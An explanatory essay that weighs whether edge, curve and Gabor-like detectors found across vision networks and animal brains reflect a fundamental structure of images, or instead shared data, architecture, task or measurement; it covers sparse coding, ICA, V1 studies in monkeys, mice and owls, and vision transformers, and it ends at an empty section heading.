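# Whether the features that vision networks learn reflect a fundamental structure of vision

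## The claim and the explanations that compete with it

An image-recognition network is a computer program that learns from example photographs to tell what a new photograph shows. Researchers who check what each part of such a network responds to keep finding the same detectors, such as ones for curves and ones for edges at a particular angle. These detectors appear in networks that different people built at different times, and some behave much like neurons in the brains of cats, monkeys and mice. Images may have a structure that leads anything good at seeing to develop the same detectors, or the networks may resemble one another because people build and train them in much the same way.

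Chris Olah discussed the more ambitious possibility in a 2021 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. He had led OpenAI's research on the insides of networks and was then helping to start the AI company Anthropic. He said that the same features form in networks with different designs and training images, and that even the connections between the features are the same. He found it tempting to think that the networks were discovering the "basic building blocks of vision that just slice up our understanding of images".

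The host, Rob Wiblin, worried that the common features might come from the pictures, since people so often train networks on cats, dogs, grass and landscapes. Olah pointed to networks trained on Places, a collection of photographs of buildings and scenes. These networks never develop the dog and cat detectors of ordinary image networks, and they have detectors for things like the angle from which the camera views a building. Yet many of the same features form in both kinds of network, especially in the early stages of processing. Wiblin then asked whether a network trained by aliens, or an alien brain, would show these features too. He guessed that lines and edges exist on any planet, while some of the more elaborate features might match things that exist only on Earth. Olah agreed and found the idea exciting, but called it "purely supposition".

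The reply about Places shows that early features do not depend on cats and dogs, but they might still depend on something broader that the two collections have in common. Both consist of photographs that people took, mostly from about head height, of things and places that matter to people. In both cases, the network is also trained to sort the photographs into named categories.

### Layers, filters and units

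To a computer, a colour photograph is three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A network passes these numbers through a series of layers, each of which works on the output of the layer before. In a convolutional network, the kind behind most of the early findings, a unit applies a filter: a small grid of weights, perhaps 3 by 3 or 5 by 5, that slides across the whole image. At each position the unit multiplies the numbers under the filter by the weights, adds up the results and replaces any negative total with zero:

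$$y(i,j)=\max\Big(0,\; b+\sum_{c}\sum_{u,v} w_c(u,v)\,x_c(i+u,\,j+v)\Big)$$

Here $x_c$ is one of the incoming grids (a colour in the first layer, an earlier unit's output in later layers), $w_c$ holds the weights for that grid, and $b$ is a constant. If $b$ is zero and the weights are positive on the left half of the filter and negative by the same amount on the right, the unit detects vertical edges. Its output is large wherever the image goes from bright on the left to dark on the right, and zero over a blank wall.

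A unit is a single artificial neuron or, in a convolutional layer, one filter and its outputs at every position. A feature is the property of the image that the unit responds to. Sometimes a feature is represented by a weighted combination of units instead of a single one, which researchers call a direction in the layer's activations. The receptive field is the part of the image that can affect a unit, and it grows with depth. With 3-by-3 filters that move one pixel at a time, a first-layer output depends on 3 by 3 pixels, a second-layer output on 5 by 5 and a third-layer output on 7 by 7. Early layers therefore respond to small local patterns, and only later layers have receptive fields large enough to contain a wheel or a face.

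A network's weights start out random, and training adjusts them. The network processes a photograph, then a program compares its answer with the correct label and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This repeats many millions of times. The usual training set is ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, a hundred or so of them kinds of dog. The procedure includes no instruction to detect edges or curves. A network with the same design but its random starting weights is a useful control, because whatever it shares with trained networks cannot come from learning.

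### The universality claim

A year before the interview, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed that analogous features, and analogous connections between them, form across networks and tasks. Olah and colleagues called this universality. It was one of three claims they labelled speculative and modelled on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong. They thought a strong claim was worth stating even if it also turned out to be wrong.

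Their evidence was, by their own account, anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors (units that respond to fine texture on one side and smoothness on the other) in four well-known convolutional networks, and a couple of low-level features had also formed in networks trained on the Places dataset. They did not know whether such features were the exception or the rule.

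For Olah and colleagues, good evidence of universality would require working out what several features are, showing that the same features form in many networks, and then showing that the same pattern of weights connects them. A high correlation between units in two networks is not enough, because detectors for fur and for dog bodies are different features that respond to many of the same photographs. Olah and colleagues would give the most weight to a case where neuroscientists learned of a new feature from a network and then found it in an animal, which they would consider "extremely strong evidence". Some neuroscientists had suggested to them that the high-low frequency detector might be a candidate. If universality held in its strongest form, researchers could draw up a kind of periodic table of visual features and use it for every network.

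Olah later offered a reason why this might happen, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. He suggested that one could perhaps describe a room without the idea of a line, but that lines give the simplest description, so different systems settle on them. He called this wild speculation, but it makes the claim easier to test because one can calculate how simple a description is. He also made the bolder claim that the idea of a dog is like a natural category in the universe. The Places networks show that a network will not form a detector for a category, however natural, without pictures of it.

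### The visual system, and whose neurons these are

Signals from the retina travel along the optic nerve and through a relay station deep in the brain to V1, an area at the back of the brain in both primates and mice. A typical V1 neuron responds to edges or stripes of a particular angle and fineness within one small region of the view, called its receptive field. In primates, the signals continue through further areas, including V4, a middle stage, to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage where neurons respond to complicated shapes and objects. Receptive fields grow along this route, much as they do through the layers of a network.

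Self and colleagues (2016) wrote in *The Effects of Context and Attention on Spiking Activity in Human Early Visual Cortex* that knowledge of single neurons in the early visual areas comes largely from cats, macaques and, more recently, mice. For people, researchers mostly had anatomy after death and indirect measures such as functional MRI, which tracks blood flow and combines the activity of many neurons in each reading. Even less was known about later visual areas. Bougou, Vanhoyland and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal tuning and population representations of shape and category in human visual cortex*, called the tuning of human neurons for shape and category "virtually unknown". They could record from such neurons only because three patients with epilepsy were already having surgery to monitor their seizures. Surgeons placed four small electrode arrays in a region that resembles monkey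 IT and removed them after two weeks. The responses followed shape much more than category, as in monkeys, which makes it more plausible that monkeys are a good model for human vision, although the evidence comes from only three people.

Single-neuron recordings from human visual cortex remain rare. In *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe*, a study of how people's brains encode objects, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded single neurons only in the medial temporal lobe, a region beyond the visual areas proper. For visual cortex they used intracranial EEG, which picks up the summed activity of many cells. A claim that networks match "the brain" should therefore specify which animal was studied and at what resolution. Olah told 80,000 Hours that researchers had already found some of these features in humans. That is right for neurons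 that respond to both a particular celebrity's face and the written name. For edges and curves, the single-neuron evidence is mostly from other animals, so the evidence in humans has to come largely from brain scans and behaviour.

### Agreement and necessity

Discussions of universality tend to conflate three claims. The first is that networks learn similar features to one another, the second is that they learn similar features to brains, and the third is that the structure of images forces this agreement, so any good visual system would need these features. Olah found the third claim tempting, and the features would be fundamental in a strong sense only if it were true. Chen and Bonner (2025) open *Universal dimensions of visual representation* with the same distinction, asking whether networks match brains because they share constraints and tasks or because both arrive at universal features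 of natural images.

Finding the same feature in many networks does not show that vision requires it. A good example comes from Olah himself, who told the Lex Fridman Podcast about his work on CLIP, a network that learns to match pictures with captions. Every network his team looked at had a unit for Donald Trump, which responded to both his face and his written name. Only some had units for Barack Obama or Hillary Clinton. The Trump unit appeared in every network, but nobody would call it a fundamental element of vision. It formed because these networks learned from what people were posting and writing about at the time.

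Agreement with brains is better evidence, but it has a similar weakness. Monkeys, mice and people have common ancestors, so finding the same feature in all three brains does not provide three independent pieces of evidence. Brains also have limits on energy and wiring that are unrelated to the structure of images. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) develop these points into an alternative explanation. (In biology, an animal's *Umwelt* is the part of the world it can sense and use. A bee's includes ultraviolet but not red.) They argue that two systems represent the world alike to the extent that their constraints overlap, and that no single best representation need exist. Light receptors have evolved independently several times, which they interpret as similar pressures producing similar solutions in some lineages, rather than as evidence for a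 single best representation.

Bosch and colleagues allow that a few features may be common to all animals. They treat edge detectors as the classic case of an optimal solution, because these detectors are the best way to break up natural images when energy is limited. Even the best candidate for a fundamental feature is therefore optimal only under an energy constraint, and anyone who calls it fundamental has to explain why every visual system would face that constraint. Olah and his critics thus disagree little about edges, but they disagree more as the features get more elaborate.

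A mechanism can also be sufficient for a task without being necessary. Earlier work on visual reasoning had suggested that a system needs feedback, meaning connections that run from later stages back to earlier ones. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments indicating that it might not. Similarly, finding curve detectors in a hundred networks that recognise objects well shows that a system with curve detectors can recognise objects, but not that a system without them would fail.

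Finding a feature in one more network adds little support to the claim that images force every good visual system to learn it, but finding a single capable network without it would be a serious problem for the claim. However, it is hard to prove that a network lacks a feature. Olah and colleagues described a network in which one layer had a clean car detector and the next layer spread the same information over units that mostly detected dogs. Anyone who checked the later layer unit by unit would have concluded that it had no feature for cars.

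### Four ways to explain the agreement away

Wiblin had shared images in mind as the explanation, and the best way to test it is to change the pictures much more drastically than Places does. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained one design from scratch on three separate sets of ten million pictures. The first set held everyday images from Instagram, street views and ImageNet, the second satellite images, and the third microscope images of cells. They then measured how well each network's activity predicted the brain responses of people looking at ordinary photographs. The type of picture, the size of the network and the amount of training each had its own effect, and the largest networks trained on the largest number of everyday pictures predicted the responses best. That counts against the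 idea that any rich supply of images leads to the same result. However, the study measured overall match, and satellite images have edges too, so the result is little evidence about any particular early feature. The volunteers were also looking at the kind of scene that only one of the three networks had trained on.

The networks' design is a possible explanation that is hard to rule out. A convolutional filter can detect only a small local pattern, and it has to detect the same pattern everywhere in the image, so it is not very surprising that first layers contain small local patterns. Every network in the original universality evidence was convolutional. The natural check is to study other designs, such as transformers, which cut the image into patches and let each patch use information from all the others. But networks with different designs may still have the same biases in practice.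 *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes image generators of two quite different designs that produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise.

The training task is another possible explanation. A network that has to name objects benefits from ignoring lighting and keeping outlines, whichever photographs it learns from. Bosch and colleagues point out that a network for telling dog breeds apart and a network for finding tumours detect different features, and that neither has the better model of the world. Even a large and varied collection of networks may hide this problem, because people tend to keep and publish networks that do something useful. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 162 networks and still warned that their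 sample leaned towards systems for tasks that people find useful.

The remaining explanation is that the agreement comes partly from how researchers measure it. Two units whose responses to three images are (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1) rank the images in opposite orders. Yet their cosine similarity, a standard score on which 1 means a perfect match, is 10/14, or about 0.71, because none of the numbers is negative. Mahner and colleagues correct for this by shuffling the images and checking how much agreement is left. Other sources of inflated agreement are harder to remove. Networks represent some features much more strongly than others, and *Representation Biases* (2026) warns that this can distort comparisons with brains. A score that mostly reflects the strongest features can make two systems look alike when they differ in everything else.

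Comparisons with brains usually add a fitting step, in which a program searches for the weighted mix of a network's units that best predicts each brain signal. This step can produce some match even for a poor network. In the experiments of Raugel and colleagues, the average correlation between predicted and actual brain responses was 0.03 before training, when the weights were random, and 0.09 after training. Simon and colleagues, who are generally optimistic about universality, concede that the apparent convergence depends crucially on the choice of measure and that the match with brains remains controversial.

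One kind of test uses neither photographs nor recordings. A theorist starts with a few assumptions about images, such as that an object can appear at any position and size, and derives mathematically the filter that would serve best. If that filter resembles those in trained networks, the resemblance cannot be due to a particular set of photographs. The theorist then has to check the assumptions carefully, because some may really be about the design of the network.

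The table lists what each explanation predicts if it alone accounts for the learned features. Several explanations may apply at once, to different degrees for different features.

| Why the feature recurs | Change the images | Change the design | Remove the training | Derive the feature without data | Look for it in a brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure of images | Stays, for any natural scenes | Stays | Goes | Follows from general facts about images | Present, even in distant species |
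| Shared images | Changes or goes | Stays | Goes | Does not follow | Present only if the animal sees similar scenes |
| Shared design | Stays | Changes or goes | Traces remain | Follows from the design alone | Present only where the wiring is similar |
| Shared task | Stays while the task does | Stays | Goes | Follows only with the task as a premise | Present only if the animal has a similar task |
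| Flattering measurement | Score stays high | Score stays high | Score stays high | Nothing to derive | High score, but single neurons lack the feature |

The shared-task explanation is hard to separate from the one based on the structure of images because the two predict nearly the same results in most columns of the table. Separating them requires networks that have the same training images and architecture but different tasks. Mahner and colleagues had a set of 25 such networks, with tasks ranging from removing noise to naming objects.

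The last column gives the test that Olah and colleagues singled out. Mice do not train on ImageNet, so shared training data cannot explain a feature found in both mice and networks. And if researchers describe a feature in networks before anyone has seen it in an animal, they cannot have read it into the network because they knew it from neuroscience. But the test cannot exclude the possibility that the feature meets a need they share, since a mouse and a network that names objects both have to find where one object stops and the next begins. Wiblin suggested a different comparison to 80,000 Hours' listeners, which is to check whether networks make the same visual mistakes as people. Two systems can easily reach the same right answer by different routes, but they are less likely to make the same mistake by accident.

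## Edge filters in the visual cortex and in the first layer of networks

Edge detectors are the strongest candidates for fundamental features, and neuroscientists knew of them decades before anyone trained a network on ImageNet. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered neurons in the visual cortex of cats that respond most to edges at a particular angle, and divided them into simple cells and complex cells. A simple cell has long zones lying side by side, where light either raises or lowers its activity, so a bar has to be in the right place as well as at the right angle to activate it strongly. A complex cell also responds most to one angle, but it keeps responding when the bar shifts slightly.

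Ringach (2004) describes the wiring that Hubel and Wiesel proposed. Neurons in the relay station between the eye and the cortex have small, round receptive fields. In their scheme, a simple cell adds up the signals of several such neurons whose receptive fields lie in a row, which gives its own receptive field an elongated zone. A complex cell then adds up the signals of several simple cells that respond best to the same angle at slightly different positions. A simple cell in this scheme does roughly what a first-layer unit in a convolutional network does.

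### The Gabor model

Neuroscientists usually describe a simple cell's receptive field as a Gabor filter, a striped pattern that fades out from its centre. Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, fitted this version to neurons in macaque V1:

$$h(x,y)=A\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{x'^2}{2\sigma_x^2}-\frac{y'^2}{2\sigma_y^2}\right)\cos(2\pi f x'+\psi)$$

$$x'=(x-x_0)\cos\theta+(y-y_0)\sin\theta,\qquad y'=-(x-x_0)\sin\theta+(y-y_0)\cos\theta$$

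The value $h(x,y)$ is the weight that the neuron gives to light at the point $(x,y)$. The cosine draws the stripes and the exponential makes them fade. The formula has eight adjustable numbers:

- $x_0$ and $y_0$ give the position of the centre.
- $\theta$ is the angle. At $\theta=0$ the stripes are vertical.
- $f$ is the spatial frequency, or fineness, in cycles per degree of the visual field. At 4 cycles per degree, a typical value a little away from the centre of a macaque's gaze, two pairs of light and dark stripes would fit across the full moon.
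- $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ set how far the pattern extends across the stripes and along them.
- $\psi$ is the phase, which shifts the stripes under the fading envelope. At $\psi=0$ a stripe sits in the middle with opposite stripes on both sides, so the filter detects a line. At $\psi=90°$ one side is positive and the other negative, so it detects an edge.
- $A$ is the overall strength.

The product $\sigma_x f$ determines how many stripes are visible within the envelope, regardless of the filter's size. When it is close to zero, the Gabor filter is just a blob.

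Ringach measured the receptive fields by showing anaesthetised monkeys a sequence of gratings that varied in angle, fineness and phase, and working out which ones tended to precede a neuron's spikes. He discarded 37 of 107 measurements because the eyes might have moved or the fits were unstable. The Gabor formula described the receptive fields of most of the remaining 70 neurons well. But the formula has eight adjustable numbers, and a good fit doesn't explain why a neuron has the receptive field it does.

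### Sparse coding, step by step

In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), the psychologists Olshausen and Field proposed an explanation based on photographs. They supposed that V1 describes each image patch as a weighted sum of patterns from a fixed set, and that each patch needs only a few of them. Such a description is sparse, meaning that most of the weights are zero or close to it.

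In symbols, $I(x,y)$ is the patch, $\phi_i(x,y)$ are the patterns, and $a_i$ are the weights, or coefficients. A program looks for the patterns and coefficients that make this cost as small as possible:

$$E=\sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y)-\sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2+\lambda\sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{s}\right)$$

The squared term is the reconstruction error, which measures the difference between the patch and its description. The other term penalizes active coefficients, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The constant $s$ puts the coefficients on a standard scale. Olshausen and Field tried $|x|$, $\log(1+x^2)$ and $-e^{-x^2}$ for $S(x)$, and all three gave similar results.

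The patterns start out random. The program takes a patch, holds the patterns still and adjusts the coefficients until the cost stops falling. It then subtracts the reconstruction $\hat I$ from the patch to see what the description missed, and changes each pattern slightly towards the missing part, in proportion to how active that pattern was:

$$\Delta\phi_i(x,y)=\eta\,\big\langle a_i\,[\,I(x,y)-\hat I(x,y)\,]\big\rangle$$

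Here $\eta$ is a small step size, and the angle brackets mean an average over 100 patches. The program also keeps rescaling the patterns. Otherwise they could grow while their coefficients shrank, which would reduce the quantity being minimized without the program learning anything about images.

Olshausen and Field ran this procedure on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural scenes in the American Northwest. They first filtered the photographs to even out the strength of coarse and fine detail, a step called whitening. The 192 patterns settled after about 400,000 patches. Nearly all were striped and confined to a small area, much like Gabor filters, and each had its own position, angle and fineness. On average they spanned 1.1 octaves (an octave is a doubling of frequency) and were 1.3 times as long as wide. The figures for V1 neurons are about 1.5 octaves and 2.

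This model had no labels and no convolution, so neither the task nor the design of image-recognition networks can explain its filters. Olshausen and Field also used artificial images to check that the procedure does not turn everything into edges. It learned single pixels from images made of a few bright pixels, and gratings that filled the whole patch from images made of a few gratings, so the edge filters came from something in the photographs.

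### Counting the coefficients for one edge

A patch of 4 by 4 pixels shows why edge patterns suit photographs. Suppose the two left columns are dark, with value −1, and the two right columns are light, with value +1. If each available pattern is a single pixel, describing the patch takes 16 coefficients, each of size 1. With $S(x)=|x|$ and $s=1$, the penalty for active coefficients is 16.

Now suppose that the set of patterns includes an edge, with −1/4 at every pixel on the left and +1/4 at every pixel on the right. Its squared values add up to 1, as they do for a single-pixel pattern, so the comparison is fair. One coefficient of size 4 reproduces the patch exactly, and the penalty drops to 4. With $S(x)=\log(1+x^2)$, the penalty drops from about 11.1 to 2.8.

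The pixel code is simpler for a patch with one bright pixel, because it needs only one coefficient, of size 1. The edge code needs 15 more patterns to describe every possible patch, and we can choose ones that also consist of plus and minus quarters. The bright pixel then requires all 16 coefficients, each of size 1/4, so their sizes add up to 4 instead of 1. Neither code is simpler for all images, but the edge code is simpler for photographs because they contain many borders and few isolated bright dots.

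*Modeling Visual Cortical Development* (Ligeralde, 2023) likens the coefficients in sparse coding to nerve impulses. An image patch with coefficients 2, 0 and 0 corresponds to one neuron that fires twice and two that do not fire. This is why people often connect sparse coding with saving energy.

### Independent component analysis and other learning rules

Engineers use independent component analysis (ICA) to separate mixed signals, such as several voices in one recording. ICA also produces edge filters when applied to photographs, as Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski reported in a 1997 paper, *The "independent components" of natural scenes are edge filters*.

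ICA looks for filters whose responses, collected over many patches, are as far as possible from a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution. In the notation of Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, the best filter is

$$w^*=\underset{\|w\|=1}{\arg\max}\;\big\langle G(w\cdot x)\big\rangle$$

where $x$ is a whitened patch, $w\cdot x$ is the filter's response to it, and $G$ measures the distance from a bell curve. A classic choice is the excess kurtosis, $G(s)=s^4-3$, which averages zero for a bell curve of variance 1. Compare a filter that gives no response to 90 per cent of patches and a response of $+\sqrt{10}$ or $-\sqrt{10}$ to the rest. Its variance is also 1, but its average $s^4$ is 10, so its excess kurtosis is 7. Edge filters behave like this because they stay silent on sky and walls and respond strongly at a border. A filter with random weights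 adds up many loosely related pixels, and such sums tend towards a bell curve.

Sparse coding and ICA are less independent of each other than they look. Brito and Gerstner (2016), in *Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle in receptive field formation*, showed that both, together with several models of how synapses change, follow versions of one rule:

$$\Delta w\propto x\,f(w\cdot x)$$

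A rule of this kind, called Hebbian after the psychologist Donald Hebb, strengthens an input that is active together with the neuron, by an amount that depends on the curve $f$. Brito and Gerstner tried ten curves on whitened patches of natural images, and seven produced localised filters with a preferred angle. Two symmetric curves produced localised filters without a preferred angle, and a straight line produced no selectivity. When they flipped the sign of the seven successful curves, the filters looked random. The exact learning rule therefore matters little, as long as it favours rare, strong responses.

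Bosch and colleagues argue that edge detectors are optimal when energy is limited, but limited energy is evidently not the only reason for a system to develop edge filters. Brito and Gerstner found that the filters form even when the network's overall activity is not sparse. *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (2025) reports localised filters in a network that had no efficiency goal and was trained on artificial data modelled on natural images.

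### Two controls: another analysis, and images without edges

Principal component analysis (PCA) also describes a patch as a weighted sum of learned patterns. The first pattern is the one along which the patches vary most. Each later pattern is at right angles to all the earlier ones and accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible. Olshausen and Field ran PCA on 8-by-8-pixel patches of natural scenes. The 64 patterns were waves spread over the whole patch, and the great majority did not resemble any known receptive field in the cortex.

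PCA uses only pairwise correlations, which measure how strongly the brightness of one pixel is related to that of another. In natural images, these correlations depend on how far apart the two pixels are and hardly at all on where in the patch they lie. Because of this symmetry under shifts, PCA produces waves that extend across the patch rather than patterns concentrated in one place.

The same photographs give edges under sparse coding and waves under PCA, so the images alone do not determine how a system breaks them into parts. If a system has to describe every patch with the same ten patterns, no other ten give a smaller squared error than PCA's. Sparse coding does better when each patch can use a different small set of patterns. Olah's guess that lines give the simplest description of a room holds if "simple" means few active parts at a time, but fails if it means a short list of parts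 for all scenes.

For the other control, researchers keep the analysis and remove the edges from the images. Any image is a sum of waves, each with a strength and a phase, which sets where its peaks fall. Olshausen and Field (1996) explain in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* that waves of many wavelengths line up at a sharp edge. Scrambling the phases while keeping the strength of every wave turns a photograph into what looks like cloudy noise, with the same spectrum and pairwise correlations but no edges. When Olshausen and Field ran PCA on such noise, the patterns looked identical to those from real scenes. Therefore, even the few PCA patterns that resemble oriented stripes do not depend on the edges in photographs.

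They made the same point with a drawing of squiggly lines. A program that copied only the statistics of pairs of pixels, up to 8 pixels apart, generated a texture without lines, while one that copied the statistics of 3 by 3 blocks of pixels reproduced the lines. Lines and edges are relations among at least three points, so the statistics of pairs can't capture them.

The corresponding argument is exact for ICA. If the noise is Gaussian, any weighted sum of its pixels follows a bell curve, and after whitening, all these curves have the same width. Every possible filter then gets the same score, so ICA does not favor edge filters over others.

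Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, carried out this control on a trained network. Each of its 100 hidden units received input from every pixel, so the design didn't force the filters to be local. The network learned to distinguish two kinds of artificial image, one of which varied over shorter distances. When the images had sharp borders, about half of the units developed filters confined to a small region, and the other half developed wave-like filters that spanned the whole image. Ingrosso and Goldt then replaced the images with Gaussian noise that had the same pairwise correlations. The network did the task almost as well, but it no longer developed localised filters.

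This experiment isolates the effect of the images, because the task and the network's design stayed the same. It also shows that a network can solve a visual task with waves alone. However, the images were artificial and the resulting filters were local blobs without a preferred angle, so the experiment explains why edge filters are localised but not why they are oriented.

### The first layers of trained networks

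AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012 and set off the current wave of deep learning, is the classic example of learned edge filters. Many of its first-layer filters look like Gabor filters with various angles and spatial frequencies. Ricci and colleagues compared them with filters they obtained by applying ICA to 100,000 ImageNet patches. The two sets look much alike, while the PCA patterns from the same patches look quite different.

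They also followed three convolutional networks through training. At the start, the responses of the first-layer filters were close to a bell curve. Their excess kurtosis rose sharply between about 1,000 and 10,000 training steps, and in AlexNet rough Gabor filters appeared at the same time and later sharpened. The timing suggests that a network trained to name objects learns edge filters because of the same statistical property that ICA searches for. This would be weak evidence alone, but it agrees with what Ingrosso and Goldt found when they removed that property.

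Gabor-like edge detectors also appear in ResNet-34, a deeper convolutional network developed after 2012. *The Shape of Events* (2026) sorts the network's 64 first-layer filters into types, one of which consists of these detectors. In the paper's comparisons, the training signal also influenced the filters. A version trained only on soft labels, which are graded answers rather than a single correct category, developed noticeably smoother filters.

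Some trained networks lack such filters. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) reports on small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs 32 pixels wide. Under all four learning rules, the first-layer filters were patches of opposing colours instead of oriented stripes. On a measure of how Gabor-like the filters were, standard training scored 1.99 and random weights 1.73, a small difference compared with the spread among filters. The untrained network matched brain scans of human V1 better than the one with standard training, so a good overall match with V1 does not prove that a network has Gabor filters. Refuting universality would take a more capable system than a small network trained on tiny pictures, but these results show that training on photographs does not always produce edge filters.

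Vision transformers, which can combine information from the whole image from the first block onwards, are a harder test of the idea that convolution is responsible. Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, showed such networks striped patches at 36 angles, with five finenesses and four phases, and recorded the responses at nine depths. The networks came from five kinds of training:

| Kind of training | Network | Where the network represents angle most clearly |
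|---|---|---|
| Matching pictures with captions | OpenCLIP | Rises, then falls with depth |
| Naming objects | DeiT III | Rises, then falls with depth |
| Matching its own outputs for altered views of a picture | DINOv2 | Stays high until about 60 per cent of the depth |
| Filling in hidden patches | MAE | Still rising at the last layer |
| Predicting the next patch | AIMv2 | Collapses within the first tenth |

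Units with a preferred angle formed under every kind of training, and their tuning was about as sharp as in V1. The number of layers made little difference to the tuning profile. The kind of training had the largest effect, mostly on how deep into the network the tuning lasted.

Two limitations make this test less decisive. First, Mohan and colleagues counted a unit as selective if it scored higher than a version of itself with the angles shuffled. A random filter will often pass this test too, because its response also changes smoothly as a grating turns. An untrained network is a better baseline, and they used one for a single OpenCLIP model. Training added selective units in that model's early and middle layers and removed them in its deep layers. Second, they averaged each response over the whole image, so the test can show that a unit prefers an angle but not that it is a localised Gabor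 filter.

Most transformers keep part of the convolutional design, because they begin by applying one set of filters to every patch of the image. Nordström (2025), in *Quick ViTs*, notes that these first filters look qualitatively different in DINOv2 and DeiT III. The two models differ in both training images and task, so the comparison does not show which is responsible. The evidence from transformers supports a general tendency to represent angle early on more strongly than it supports a standard set of first-layer filters.

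Few experiments test whether a system needs such filters. Adorante, Spieler and Levina (2026), in *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity*, gave each artificial neuron either a group of related inputs, such as neighbouring sound frequencies or one direction of motion, or the same number of inputs chosen at random. The related inputs improved accuracy, but as the individual neurons became more powerful, this advantage disappeared in the spoken-digit task and shrank in the hand-gesture task. The study did not test edge filters on photographs, but its results suggest that the value of an orderly receptive field depends partly on how simple the neuron is. A visual system built from more capable neurons might therefore need such receptive fields less.

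### Where the filters and V1 disagree

Ringach compared his macaque measurements with the filters that sparse coding and ICA had produced. He found that the filters had more stripes than the monkey receptive fields and lacked the blob-like ones, with little preference for any angle, that are common in monkey V1. The monkey receptive fields also tended to be either symmetric, like a line detector, or antisymmetric, like an edge detector, with fewer in between.

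Later models addressed much of this criticism. In 2007 Martin Rehn and Friedrich Sommer published a version of sparse coding that limits the number of active neurons instead of their total activity. It learned the variety of filter shapes that the original model lacked. Another objection was that the original learning procedure requires each synapse to use information about distant neurons. SAILnet, which Ligeralde describes, uses spiking neurons and only local information, and still learns filters that resemble V1 receptive fields.

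These repairs make sparse coding more believable as a model of V1, but they came after the measurements. Brito and Gerstner found that the mix of filter shapes depends heavily on the number of neurons and on how the modeller filters the images beforehand, which leaves considerable room to adjust the result. Sparse coding predicts localised, oriented filters fairly reliably, but it does not predict the particular mix found in monkeys.

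A more basic problem is that the Gabor model does not describe many V1 neurons well. *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images* points out that many are neither simple nor complex cells, and that the classical models often fail to predict their responses to natural images. Walker, Sinz and colleagues tested the Gabor model directly in mice (*Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, 2019). They recorded more than 2,000 V1 neurons in each of five awake mice while the animals saw 5,000 natural images. They then trained a digital twin, a network that predicts how the recorded neurons respond to any image.

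The researchers used the digital twin to search for the image that would most excite each neuron. They started from noise and repeatedly changed the pixels in whatever direction raised the predicted response. The resulting images contained sharp corners, checkerboards and curved strokes, and did not look like Gabor filters. Over the following days, the researchers showed these images to the mice and recorded the responses of the same neurons. In one mouse, 131 of 150 neurons responded more strongly to the synthetic image than to the best Gabor pattern. The difference was statistically significant for 93 of them, and only 2 neurons responded significantly more strongly to the Gabor pattern.

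The real neurons confirmed the predictions, so one cannot dismiss the odd images as quirks of the digital twin. But these neurons can still be tuned to edges, since a neuron can respond to edges and even more strongly to a corner. When Walker and colleagues fitted a simple linear filter to each of the same neurons, some of the filters looked like Gabor filters. They had also selected neurons that responded reliably and that their models predicted well. They suggest that small animals like mice may extract complicated features early because they have smaller brains, in which case monkeys might differ.

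V1 also has properties that standard networks lack. For example, its neurons suppress one another's responses, and the centre of the visual field takes up a disproportionate share of its area. Pogoncheff, Granley and Beyeler (2023), in *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture*, built such properties into a convolutional network, and its match with macaque V1 improved considerably. This suggests that training on photographs is not enough to produce V1.

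Networks learn their edge filters from pictures, but in many mammals V1 neurons already prefer particular angles when the eyes first open. Ligeralde discusses one possible source of training, the waves of spontaneous activity that cross the developing retina before birth or before the eyes open. Evolution may also have built part of this tuning into the wiring. Either way, an animal does not have to learn edge filters from the scenes around it, though experience later maintains and refines the tuning.

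### Oriented neurons in the owl

Since mammals may all have inherited their edge detectors from one ancestor, birds are a better test. Birds and mammals diverged more than 300 million years ago, and the bird forebrain lacks the six-layered cortex that contains V1 in mammals. In 1976 Jack Pettigrew and Masakazu Konishi recorded from the visual Wulst, a bulge at the top of the barn owl's forebrain. They found neurons that responded most strongly to edges at a particular angle, as in cats and monkeys. Many were also sensitive to the small differences between the two eyes' views that reveal distance.

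Owls and mammals most likely evolved orientation-selective neurons separately, although brain tissue rarely fossilises and nobody can check whether their common ancestor had them. Independent evolution would make the owl stronger evidence that these features are fundamental to vision than another mammal would be, and far stronger than another network trained on ImageNet. But owls, cats and monkeys all have forward-facing eyes and judge depth by comparing the two views, and oriented edges help align those views. The owl is therefore stronger evidence against common descent as the explanation for the similarity than against a shared task.

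## Eight filters that recur through the layers of convolutional networks

First-layer filters are easy to inspect because they act directly on the colours of an image. Later filters act on the outputs of earlier units, and in most convolutional networks they look like noise. In one popular design, however, the later filters are readable, and the same few shapes appear at almost every depth. Some of these shapes also follow from a mathematical theory that uses no photographs, so they can help test whether learned features reflect a fundamental structure of vision in a way that the first layer alone could not.

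### Depthwise convolution

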